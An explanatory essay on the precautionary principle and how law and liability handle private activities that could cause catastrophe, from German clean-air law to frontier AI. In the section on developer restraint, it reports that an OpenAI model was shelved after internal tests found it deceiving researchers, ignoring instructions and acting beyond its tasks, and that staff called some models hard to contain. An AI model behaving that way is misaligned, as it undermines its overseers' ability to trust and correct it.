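# The precautionary principle and the regulation of private activities that could cause catastrophe

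## What is the precautionary principle, and which private activities does it concern?

The precautionary principle is a family of rules about how governments should treat serious threats that science has not yet confirmed. Under the mildest version, scientific uncertainty does not justify ignoring such a threat. Under the most demanding version, anyone who wants to run a dangerous activity must first show that it is safe enough. The principle comes from environmental law, but people now also apply it to food, medicines, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence, often where a private firm would benefit from an activity and people outside it would be harmed if it failed.

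A large chemical plant is a typical case. The owners collect the profit, customers get cheaper paint or fertiliser, and on most days the neighbours lose little. But if a storage tank fails and releases a toxic cloud, the neighbours bear the worst of the accident, though they had no say in the tank's design. The West German federal government's guidelines on environmental precaution (Bundesregierung, 1986) noted that as plants had grown, the reach of a severe accident had spread far beyond the factory site. According to the guidelines, no West German plant was known to have had an accident with heavy loss of life in recent decades, which they credited to automation and better safety engineering. Smaller accidents still damaged the environment every year, and a few killed people. The country had therefore not seen the worst case, but this record was as consistent with luck as with a safe industry.

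Economists call the neighbours' exposure an externality, meaning a harm or risk that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity and profit from it. Von Koller (2021), in *Wie Umweltschutz vor 50 Jahren begann* ("How environmental protection began 50 years ago"), a look back at Germany's first environmental programme, follows the textbooks in describing environmental damage as first of all a problem of external effects that nobody has charged to their source. Many externalities are mild and repeated, like soot on washing, and a government can measure and price them. A catastrophic risk, by contrast, is a chance of harm so large or irreversible that compensation and later correction would largely fail. The precautionary principle matters most where an externality is also a catastrophic risk and nobody can say how likely the harm is.

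A government can regulate the operator of a dangerous activity before any harm occurs, through licences, technical standards or bans, or it can rely on liability, where courts order compensation afterwards. Germany's *Federal Immission Control Act* (1990) does both ("immission" means pollution, noise or vibration at the point where it reaches people and things). Anyone who wants to build an installation that is particularly likely to harm its surroundings needs a licence, which the authority grants only if the operator will take state-of-the-art precautions. Once the licence is final, neighbours lose their ordinary civil-law right to have the plant shut down. They can still demand protective measures or, where those are technically impossible or uneconomic, compensation, but only for damage they have actually suffered.

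When the state regulates an activity before any harm occurs, the public gets scrutiny in advance and in exchange gives up part of its power to object later. Liability alone requires less of the state, since no official has to understand a plant before it opens. But liability works only if the victims can find out who harmed them, the operator can pay, and money is of some use afterwards. With a catastrophic risk the last two conditions tend to fail, which is why arguments about precaution are mostly about regulation before the event.

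### From German clean-air law to Rio

Scholars disagree about how far back the idea goes. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994), Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen traces it to a German socio-legal tradition of the 1930s and its notion of good household management. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, points to German clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s. The idea is well documented from October 1971, when Willy Brandt's government sent parliament the environmental programme of the Bundesregierung (1971). In it, the interior minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote that environmental protection must prevent damage through *Vorsorge* and planning, not merely react to it. *Vorsorge* means foresight or provision, and Germans also use the word for saving towards old age. The programme also contained the rule that whoever burdens the environment should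 pay for it, so the two principles entered German policy together.

The clean-air act followed on 15 March 1974, according to the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) in *Federal Immissions Control Act Event*. The agency writes in *Precautionary principle* that the federal government declared *Vorsorge* a guiding principle of its environmental policy in 1976 and again in 1986.

The 1986 guidelines give the clearest account of what precaution adds to older law. The state already had to avert danger, which meant harm that was sufficiently probable, judging by general experience or science, and not just a remote possibility. Precaution also covers less certain harms. The German government followed a December 1985 ruling by the Federal Administrative Court that authorities must also consider harms they cannot rule out only because current knowledge neither confirms nor refutes the causal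 link. The court treated such a case as a "potential for concern" (*Besorgnispotential*), not yet a danger. The government required any measures to be necessary, suitable and proportionate, and officials had to weigh the economic cost against the gain in environmental quality. The German original therefore does not fit the description critics sometimes give of precaution as a refusal to weigh costs.

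The philosopher Hans Jonas made the best-known moral argument for the principle. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reports general agreement that Jonas laid its theoretical foundation in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), although Jonas never mentions the principle explicitly. Jonas held that modern technology had put future generations at risk, and he recommended a "heuristics of fear", which gives gloomy forecasts more weight than hopeful ones. Bertrand (2019) discusses a stronger claim by the scholar Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, that Jonas formulated the principle himself. That is hard to accept as a claim about policy, because the German programme came eight years before the book.

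Jonas also saw that a warning can seem mistaken because it worked, a problem that precaution has faced ever since. "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy and Faith*, and he thought it unjust to deride the alarmists later because things had not turned out so badly. His point is fair, but the same reasoning can also be used to defend a false alarm, since a disaster that a warning prevented looks the same from the outside as one that was never going to happen.

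International bodies took up the idea in the 1980s, beginning with the World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982. In 1987 the ministers of the North Sea states accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before "absolutely clear scientific evidence" had established a causal link. In 1990 they went much further, promising action on persistent, toxic substances "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Later drafters had to choose between waiving clear evidence and waiving any evidence of causation, or find a position in between.

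### Three formulations and their parts

The United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, contains a cautiously worded version of the principle. Under Principle 15, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty" is not a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". States are to apply this approach "according to their capabilities". These qualifiers give governments considerable discretion, and Principle 15 does not specify how much scientific certainty is enough.

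In January 1998, 32 activists, scholars, scientists and treaty negotiators met at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in the United States, and wrote a bolder version of the principle. They objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims with the hard job of proving what harmed them (Science and Environmental Health Network, *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, 1998). Their statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", whether or not the harm is serious, and even if "some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It also calls for an open and democratic procedure that examines every alternative,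 including not going ahead.

The *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), issued by the European Commission, the European Union's executive, is the most lawyerly of the three. It separates the decision whether to act, which it calls "eminently political", from the choice of measures. Officials may invoke the principle only after someone has identified a potentially dangerous effect and a scientific evaluation has found "reasonable grounds for concern" but left the risk unsettled. The view of a credible minority of scientists can suffice. Officials may then fund research, inform the public, impose a ban or decide to do nothing. Before adopting any measure, they should compare the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. The measure should be proportionate, consistent with earlier ones, and open to review as the science develops.

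The Commission also insisted that the principle is a tool for decision-makers, distinct from the caution that scientists build into their data. Some philosophers would instead give evidence of harm extra weight in the assessment itself, much as Jonas suggested. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports Harris and Holm's (2002) objection that habitually discounting evidence in one direction will distort people's beliefs in the long run.

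Theorists usually break such formulations into parts before comparing them. In *Formalizing the Precautionary Principle*, Hausken (2018) uses four parts: threat, uncertainty, action and command (how binding the action is). For regulating private firms, it helps to treat command as part of the response and to ask separately who must prove what. The table adds German law as the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, describes it.

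| Formulation | How serious a threat | How much evidence | What response | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German law, per the Umweltbundesamt | Damage to the environment | Plausible or serious indications | Anything from gathering information to a ban, in proportion | The state shows the indications; the polluter may then have to refute them |
| United Nations, Rio, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Less than full certainty, with no minimum | Cost-effective measures | No rule |
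| Science and Environmental Health Network, Wingspread, 1998 | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causal links may be unproven | Precautionary measures, after a review of all alternatives | The proponent carries the burden |
| European Commission, 2000 | Effects at odds with the chosen level of protection | An identified hazard and reasonable grounds for concern | Proportionate, reviewable measures, or none | Producers, where the law requires prior approval; otherwise case by case |

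The last two columns separate the weak version of the principle from the strong one. Under the weak version, modeled on Rio, uncertainty is not a sufficient reason to postpone cost-effective protection. A government may act, but it may also decline to for another reason, such as expense. Under the strong version, the activity must be restricted until its operator shows that it is acceptably safe. Wingspread is the usual example, although its "precautionary measures" could mean something as mild as a warning label, and it sets no standard for what the proponent has to prove. The Science and Environmental Health Network went further in its announcement, which said that those responsible for an activity must vouch for its "harmlessness", a test that hardly any industrial activity could pass.

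Suppose that five years of studies on a new solvent don't establish whether it is harmful. If the regulator has to prove harm, the solvent probably stays on sale, but if the maker has to prove safety, it stays off the market. The burden of proof therefore decides the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Requiring proof of harm risks false negatives, meaning permission for an activity that turns out to cause the feared harm, while requiring proof of safety risks false positives, meaning restrictions on an activity that would have proved safe or worth its risks.

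In 1986 the West German government expected the European inventory of existing chemicals to list about 98,000 substances, and it conceded that scientists knew enough about the long-term, low-dose effects on people for only a few of them. With so many substances, a state that must prove harm one substance at a time will never catch up, but demanding proof of safety for all of them at once would force most of them off the market.

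In practice, governments mix the versions. The European Commission noted that Europe and many other countries already require approval before anyone sells a drug, a pesticide or a food additive, so the law treats these products as hazardous until the business shows otherwise. The Commission refused to make this burden of proof a general rule. The strong version is therefore ordinary law for some products, and the dispute is about how far to extend it. When the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the principle contradicts itself, he is chiefly criticizing the strong version as a rule for everything.

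### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

All these documents use the word "uncertainty" loosely, but decision theorists distinguish between its meanings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "risk" only for situations in which the possible outcomes are known and have probabilities. For example, a fire insurer with decades of claims on file faces risk in this sense.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is a situation in which people know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a lake that seems to be dying. Some scientists think that adding iron acetate would save it, others that it will recover anyway, and others that it will die regardless. Everyone agrees that the treatment would do some harm to the land animals that drink there. Nobody has grounds for assigning a probability to any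 of the three opinions, and it is not obvious whether treating the lake or leaving it alone is the cautious course.

Under ignorance, people do not know all the possible outcomes. The West German government came close to admitting such ignorance in 1986, when it wrote that the extent of forest damage in central Europe had shown that its information and forecasting tools were inadequate. It added that similar damage to other ecosystems might at first go unnoticed.

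The distinction affects how useful each formulation is. Rio's cost-effectiveness test is easy to apply to a risk, but its meaning is unclear under Knightian uncertainty, because the expected benefit of a measure depends on probabilities that nobody knows. The Commission's version works better under uncertainty, but it presupposes an identified hazard, so it gives little guidance under ignorance. To help find hazards not yet identified, the German guidelines of 1986 called for permanent observation plots in the main ecosystems and a bank of stored environmental samples for later analysis.

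### How frontier AI entered the debate

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems built on them, comes mostly from private companies. The worry resembles the one about the chemical plant, but on a larger scale, because developers and customers take most of the immediate gains while the worst accident could affect everyone. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) apply the precautionary principle to the possibility that AI causes human extinction. They argue that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI development, though lawyers still dispute the principle's standing in international law. Extinction is irreversible, and scientists have no agreed probability for it.

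Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the AI researchers who answered thought AI could trigger a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". The survey predates the present generation of systems and records opinions, which Druzin and colleagues do not treat as a measure of probability. Most of the experts who give warnings, they write, call the danger unclear rather than likely, and in their view precaution is appropriate when there is an unclear danger of something irreversible. They also doubt that the companies will hold back voluntarily. An open letter in March 2023 asked for a six-month pause in development, but no pause followed, and competition between American and Chinese developers has since intensified.

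Applying the principle to software extends it beyond environmental degradation, the subject of Principle 15. There is a precedent for this, since the European Commission applied a treaty provision on the environment to human, animal and plant health as well. The risks of AI also fall into more than one of the categories above. Some feared outcomes, such as a system that its makers can no longer control, are easy to name but hard to assign probabilities to, which makes them cases of Knightian uncertainty. Other harms may not have been identified yet. A regulator who wanted to use the Commission's version would have to name the hazard and evaluate it scientifically, and could not rely on the size of the possible loss alone.

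## Why might private operators take more catastrophic risk than society would accept?

Druzin and colleagues doubt that AI companies will hold back voluntarily. Even a well-run firm that fully understands a danger can accept more of it than the public would, because it weighs only the losses it would have to pay for. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, worked out in the 1980s when this happens and what governments can do about it.

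*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compared lawsuits after an accident with safety rules that apply before it. Firms often know their own risks better than officials do, which favours lawsuits, since a firm that expects to pay for accidents can decide which precautions are worth taking. Lawsuits can also be cheaper to run. But rules have the advantage when a firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes or its victims may never sue. Shavell thought existing practice was broadly sensible, since the law leaves ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulates serious hazards to health and the environment. A companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), found that neither method is necessarily better and that using both generally works better than using one.

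For frontier AI, there are strong arguments both for and against relying on liability. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, notes that the leading developers have more expertise and money than their regulators, and that a model may be out of date before a rule about it takes effect. Both points favor liability, but he also argues that no single developer could pay for a large enough catastrophe. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that developers would probably escape liability for many harms that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, because nobody could establish who caused them.

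### A firm that cannot pay

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages that a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how this weakens the deterrent effect of liability. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs $100,000 like one that costs $30,000, since either would take everything. Similarly, a utility with $100 million in assets may spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars in damage.

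In a simplified version of Shavell's model, a firm spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that causes a loss *L*. Society does best when the firm minimises *x + p(x)L*, the cost of care plus the expected loss. But a firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *L*, and which cares only about its average financial result, minimises *x + p(x)y*. The larger the gap between *L* and *y*, the less care it takes.

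Suppose that a firm with $100 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $2 trillion in damage, and that a $5 billion safety measure would halve the risk. The measure would reduce the expected damage from $20 billion to $10 billion, so its benefit to society is twice its cost. But the firm can lose at most $100 billion, so the measure would reduce its expected liability only from $1 billion to $0.5 billion, and the firm declines to pay for it.

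The answer depends partly on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table rests on the assumption that a court would count the $5 billion measure as part of the required care.

| Whose losses count | Expected loss without the measure | Expected loss with it | Saving | Worth $5 billion? |
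|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society's | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
| The firm's, under strict liability | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| The firm's, under negligence | $1 billion | Nothing | $1 billion | No |

The negligence rule gives this firm twice the incentive that strict liability does, because taking the measure frees it from liability. A firm would need $500 billion in assets to have enough incentive to buy the measure under negligence, and $1 trillion under strict liability. Shavell proved that, in general, a firm needs fewer assets to take the efficient level of care under negligence than under strict liability.

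Under a negligence rule, however, a careful firm pays nothing for the risk that remains, so it has no reason to ask whether it should run the activity at all. Strict liability gives it a reason to ask, but a judgment-proof firm still gets the answer wrong. If the project in the example earned the firm $8 billion and benefited nobody else, the firm would go ahead because it expects to pay only $1 billion in damages. Society would lose, because even with the safety measure the project costs $15 billion in care and expected damage.

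Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, tested whether AI developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if their investors kept backing them. He concluded, to his own surprise, that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem. But he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover, not as an estimate of the damage AI could cause. Friedman compares a possible AI catastrophe with Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion in damage, and with the COVID-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, more than even the richest developers could pay.

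A developer's assets may also shrink just when victims need compensation. Much of a young AI company's value lies in its algorithms, its staff and the confidence of its investors, and that value could disappear quickly after a disaster. The government might then provide emergency services, loans or contracts, especially if it thought the industry vital to national security. A firm that expects such help has even less reason to pay for safety.

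Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. This is an appeal to intuition, but the simple model does omit the fact that people who run AI companies care about more than the money they already have. The prospect of future profits could make them more careful, because bankruptcy would end those profits, or less careful, if the profits go to the first company to develop a technology.

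### Races, copied research and the most optimistic firm

Friedman argues that the first company with a highly capable general-purpose model may win customers, easier access to capital and geopolitical influence. A developer that moves staff and computing power from capabilities to safety therefore risks falling behind rivals that do not. All of them might prefer to go slower, but each has a reason to keep up the pace. Musk has said that he was slow to pursue AI until he decided it would arrive with or without him, and that he could "either be a spectator or a participant".

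Competition encourages some safety work. Customers notice when a chatbot invents facts, so developers have good commercial reasons to fix that. But customers can't tell whether one model is slightly less likely than another to contribute to a disaster that has never happened. Trout cites reports of companies that rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Both fit the prediction that competition leads companies to neglect rare, severe accidents in particular, though neither measures how much the companies underspend.

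Safety research is also easy to copy. If one developer spends $1 billion on a way to detect deception in AI models and the method becomes public, its rivals can use it at little cost. The public gains each time a rival adopts the method, but the developer earns nothing from that use and may lose the lead that the money could have bought. This is the usual economic argument for public research grants, and Trout thinks it applies most to exploratory work with high upfront costs.

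Even if every developer put the public first, having more developers would still increase the risk. Suppose five developers estimate the chance that a new kind of model will escape control, and the true chance is 10%. Their estimates are 2%, 6%, 10%, 14% and 18%, which average 10%. If each is willing to release the model at any risk below 5%, the one that estimated 2% will release it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. The more people can each act alone, the more likely it is that one of them acts on a mistake. A similar effect occurs in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In an AI race, the developer in front may be the one that most underestimates the danger. If small accidents were frequent, such a firm would soon learn to estimate the risk better, but if accidents are rare and catastrophic,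 it may not discover its mistake until a catastrophe happens.

### What holds the developers back

Concern for reputation is one force that can make operators more careful. According to Trout, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania damaged the whole American industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong. The operators realised that they were "hostages of each other" and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though it was created only after the accident and was backed by federal regulators who could revoke a licence. Concern for a shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the plant's owner sued the manufacturer and embarrassing facts began to come out, other operators pressed for a settlement to avoid more bad publicity.

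Insurers have a direct financial reason to prevent only the accidents they cover. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any single claim. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks more broadly. New firms sell cover for AI products, but only for small and medium losses. Few insurers would therefore lose much in an AI catastrophe, so they have little reason to inspect developers for that risk.

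Staff may have more influence, because an AI company without its researchers is not worth much. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman returned within days. Employees could overrule a board, though they used that power to restore a chief executive and not to delay a product.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October, after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarised reports that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive the researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI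 Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported OpenAI's confirmation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

This is evidence of restraint, since OpenAI gave up a launch before any public accident had forced it to. But the cost was probably modest. Gangwar notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before, so it had other new products to sell. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). Paying customers would also have minded the faults, because few businesses want an agent that lies to them and opens applications without permission. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle dangers that customers would never notice.

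That same September, Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Calling for a general slowdown while launching three models in a month is how a company would behave if it wanted everyone to slow down but did not want to do so alone, though it might also look hypocritical.

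Two months later, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. She spoke to more than two dozen sources, who described models that had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The sources were not a random sample of staff, and alarmed people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But they have access to the models, and many would lose money if their employer slowed down.

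Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If that is right, withholding a model removes only part of the risk, and the rest depends on decisions inside the company that customers, insurers and neighbours cannot see. The events of 2026 show that developers sometimes hold back and that their own staff doubt this will be enough.

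### How the United States pays for nuclear accidents

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a private industry whose worst accident could bankrupt the firm responsible. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when insurers would not cover the full risk of a reactor and utilities would not build without protection. Under the act, each large plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, payable in yearly instalments. With roughly 95 reactors in the scheme, the total is about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims.

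The cap subsidises risk compared with a world in which operators paid for everything, because damage above $16 billion falls on victims or taxpayers. But operators would not have paid for everything without the act either. A single power company might have gone bankrupt well below $16 billion, especially if it held its reactor in a separate subsidiary. Japanese law set no cap on the liability of the company that ran the Fukushima plant, and the government still had to rescue it after the 2011 accident. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the American cap was worth less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor, but that estimate depends on how likely a severe accident is, which is disputed.

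The act does better at compensating victims than at deterring accidents. An operator that causes a disaster pays the same contribution per reactor as one that had nothing to do with it. The risk of losing its own plant and its licence gives it a stronger reason to be careful. In principle, the shared layer, which Congress added in 1975, gave operators a reason to watch one another, but Trout observes that they set up no mutual insurer and no effective system of self-regulation until after Three Mile Island. They then began paying premiums in advance to a mutual, which requires its members to belong to the inspection institute and uses the institute's findings when it sets premiums.

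### Making AI developers pay

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It defines a catastrophe as an event, or series of events within a year, that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause such harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own. Nor could they use contracts to shift liability to their customers. A developer that released a model's weights, the numbers that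 allow anyone to run or modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

The best argument for the bill is that strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, which outsiders cannot easily do when the developer holds the records of its design and testing. For an accident that costs $5 billion, a rich developer would then be liable for close to the full amount and able to pay it. The rule changes little for the $2 trillion accident in the example, because the developer could not pay damages that large even if the claim were easier to win.

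Mark Geistfeld, a scholar of tort law at New York University, objected in 2026 that strict liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect. In the worked example, a firm with between $500 billion and $1 trillion in assets would buy the safety measure under a negligence rule but not under strict liability, so strict liability would leave the public in more danger. The public can also lose if developers withhold useful products or charge more for them. Neither point is decisive, since a negligence rule works this well only if courts can tell what proper care was and victims can show that it was missing. The institute's bill would keep negligence claims alongside the new ones, but firms could no longer escape liability by being careful, so they would lose the stronger incentive that a negligence rule gives them.

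Friedman proposes shared residual liability, under which the other frontier developers would pay for any damage that the developer responsible could not cover, in shares based on how risky each of them was. He expects them to monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. A firm might take more risk if its rivals share the cost. Friedman's main answer is to have the others pay only after the firm responsible has run out of money. But he notes that bankruptcy could destroy a company that was close to a safety breakthrough or hand its technology to someone less careful.

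If the firm in the example had four rivals of the same size, the industry could pay $500 billion. Halving the risk would save the five firms $2.5 billion in expected liability, half the price of the measure. They would need $1 trillion between them before the measure paid for itself. An industry that includes the largest technology groups might come close, provided that their wealth survived the catastrophe. The firms would also have to know what was happening in one another's laboratories, and the nuclear operators' slow start suggests that sharing liability is not enough to make firms monitor one another.

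Governments could also require developers to buy insurance, which a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy voluntarily. If the firm in the example bought $2 trillion of cover, 95% of the premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise never bear. A requirement would make the firm pay for those losses in advance, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe it. His earlier paper describes a utility worth $200 million that has to carry $1 billion of insurance. If the insurer cannot see how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them less than it would without insurance, because the insurer now pays for their mistakes and the utility no longer fears losing its $200 million.

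Commercial insurance is also too small to change the firm's incentives much. Even if the insurer priced the risk perfectly, adding a $20 billion policy to the example firm's own assets would increase the amount it saves by taking the safety measure from $0.5 billion to $0.6 billion. Trout therefore puts more weight on insurers' efforts to prevent accidents than on their payouts. He wants a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, preferably through a single mutual owned by the developers, which would inspect its members, set standards and fund safety research. This is the most plausible case for insurance, though Trout works in the industry. It also depends on whether the mutual would be strict with its owners before an accident had frightened them.

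Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors buy a bond that pays high interest, and if a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage. A government could require developers to issue such bonds. A safer developer would then pay less interest, and the public could see from the interest rate how risky investors thought the developer was. But the entire market for catastrophe bonds is worth tens of billions of dollars. Investors can price a hurricane bond using long records of past storms, but there are no comparable records for AI disasters. They also like hurricane bonds because hurricanes rarely bring down the stock market, whereas an AI catastrophe might.

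All of these schemes fail when the harm leaves nobody to sue. A threat to collect money after an accident deters a firm only if owing the money would make the firm worse off. If the accident killed everyone, there would be no plaintiff, court or company left, and a debt of any size would make the outcome no worse for the firm's owners. Executives do have a serious motive to protect their own lives, but each weighs one life against the possible gains, while the public has more than eight billion lives at stake. An executive who believes that a rival will build the same system anyway may also not expect to be any safer for holding back.

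A charge that developers pay in advance could still affect them. Trout has proposed that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums for disasters that no private company will insure. He acknowledges that for extinction this would amount to a tax on risk, since nobody could collect on the policy. With no market to set the rate, officials would have to estimate how likely each developer was to cause the disaster and how much its precautions helped, which is the same judgement they would have to make to license or forbid the activity.

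## Is declining to regulate a decision for which governments are responsible?

When liability cannot make a firm pay for a catastrophic risk, the public carries that risk unless a government steps in. A government that stays out may seem to have done nothing, and so to owe nobody an explanation. The argument that it has in fact made a choice runs as follows:

1. The state already decides who may impose which risks on whom.
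2. If it leaves a dangerous activity alone, it assigns the risk to bystanders.
3. That assignment has an expected cost.
4. Inaction therefore needs a justification as much as action does.

The state protects a dangerous plant from neighbours who object, even if no inspector has ever visited it. If a neighbour breaks into a chemical plant and shuts off its pumps to protect her family, the police will arrest her. If she sues, a judge will apply the state's own rules about which dangers she has to tolerate. German law takes away her right to have a licensed plant closed, and the US Congress has capped what nuclear operators owe their neighbours. Governments are therefore responsible for declining to regulate a danger unless they did not know about it and could not reasonably have discovered it.

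Declining to regulate an activity leaves bystanders with the risk in some cases but not all. A skydiver mostly endangers herself, and a rich factory owner can pay for the soot on his neighbours' washing. The operator of an activity that could cause a catastrophe usually can't pay for the damage, so bystanders do bear the risk in the cases that matter most. But restrictions also impose risks on people who did not choose them. A government that blocks a useful drug, for example, leaves patients with the disease.

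The expected harm is harder to establish. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) considers a one-in-a-million chance that OpenAI's GPT-5, then about to be released, would kill all eight billion people, which gives an expected 8,000 deaths. He gives this figure serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. He also had to assume the probability. Under Knightian uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, nobody can calculate the expected harm at all. Still, a government that leaves this harm out of its reasoning is treating the probability as zero, which is also an assumption made without evidence.

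Only the harm that regulation would have prevented can be attributed to inaction. If a foreign company would build the same system anyway, a ban at home might remove only a tenth of the risk, and the government's decision not to impose one would account for 800 of those 8,000 deaths.

Most of the disagreement is about the words "as much as" in the conclusion. Someone can accept that inaction is a choice with bad consequences and still think that a government needs better reasons to restrict people than to leave them alone.

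### Two ways to be wrong

The economist Kim Kaivanto's *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025) includes both kinds of mistake in one calculation. The calculation comes from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that deals with how strong a signal should be before anyone acts on it.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new activity is harmful. Permitting it would cost society $2 trillion if it is harmful, and banning it would cost $10 billion in lost benefits if it is harmless. Each cost in the table is relative to the right decision in its column.

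| | The activity is harmful (1%) | The activity is harmless (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| The government restricts it | Correct restriction: society avoids the harm | False positive: society loses $10 billion |
| The government permits it | False negative: society loses $2 trillion | Correct permission: society keeps the benefits |

A ban costs $9.9 billion on average and permission costs $20 billion, so without further evidence the government should ban the activity. If it can run a test first, Kaivanto's rule tells it how to use the result. Let *L* be the number of times likelier the result is for a harmful activity than for a harmless one. The government should restrict the activity if

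*L* > (0.99 × $10 billion) / (0.01 × $2 trillion) ≈ 0.5.

It should therefore restrict even on a result that points slightly towards safety, because the mistake of permitting is so much more expensive.

How much the test matters depends on how good it is. A poor test might score a harmful activity above a harmless one only 56% of the time. Its results would almost never be reassuring enough to change the decision, so the government should restrict the activity without waiting, which Kaivanto calls a red light. A better test, which ranks such pairs correctly 76% of the time, is worth following and would lower the average cost to about $8 billion, although the government would still restrict a harmless activity 58% of the time. In this middle region, which Kaivanto calls an amber light, the government waits and monitors.

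If the chance of harm were 0.1% instead of 1%, permission would cost $2 billion on average and a ban almost $10 billion. With the poor test, the government should then permit the activity. Counting the cost of inaction can therefore support either a ban or permission, depending on the probability of harm. The weaker the science, the more the decision depends on the prior probability and the costs of the two mistakes.

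Kaivanto uses the calculation to settle the dispute between the precautionary principle and the "innovation principle". An industry group, the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, has promoted the innovation principle since 2013. Under it, EU institutions should fully assess how any proposed rule would affect innovation. Critics regard it as a way to neutralise precaution. Kaivanto argues that the weak version only requires officials to count false positives, just as the weak precautionary principle requires them not to ignore false negatives, and a government can do both. The strong versions are incompatible because supporters of each treat one kind of mistake as infinitely bad, so they cannot trade it off against anything else.

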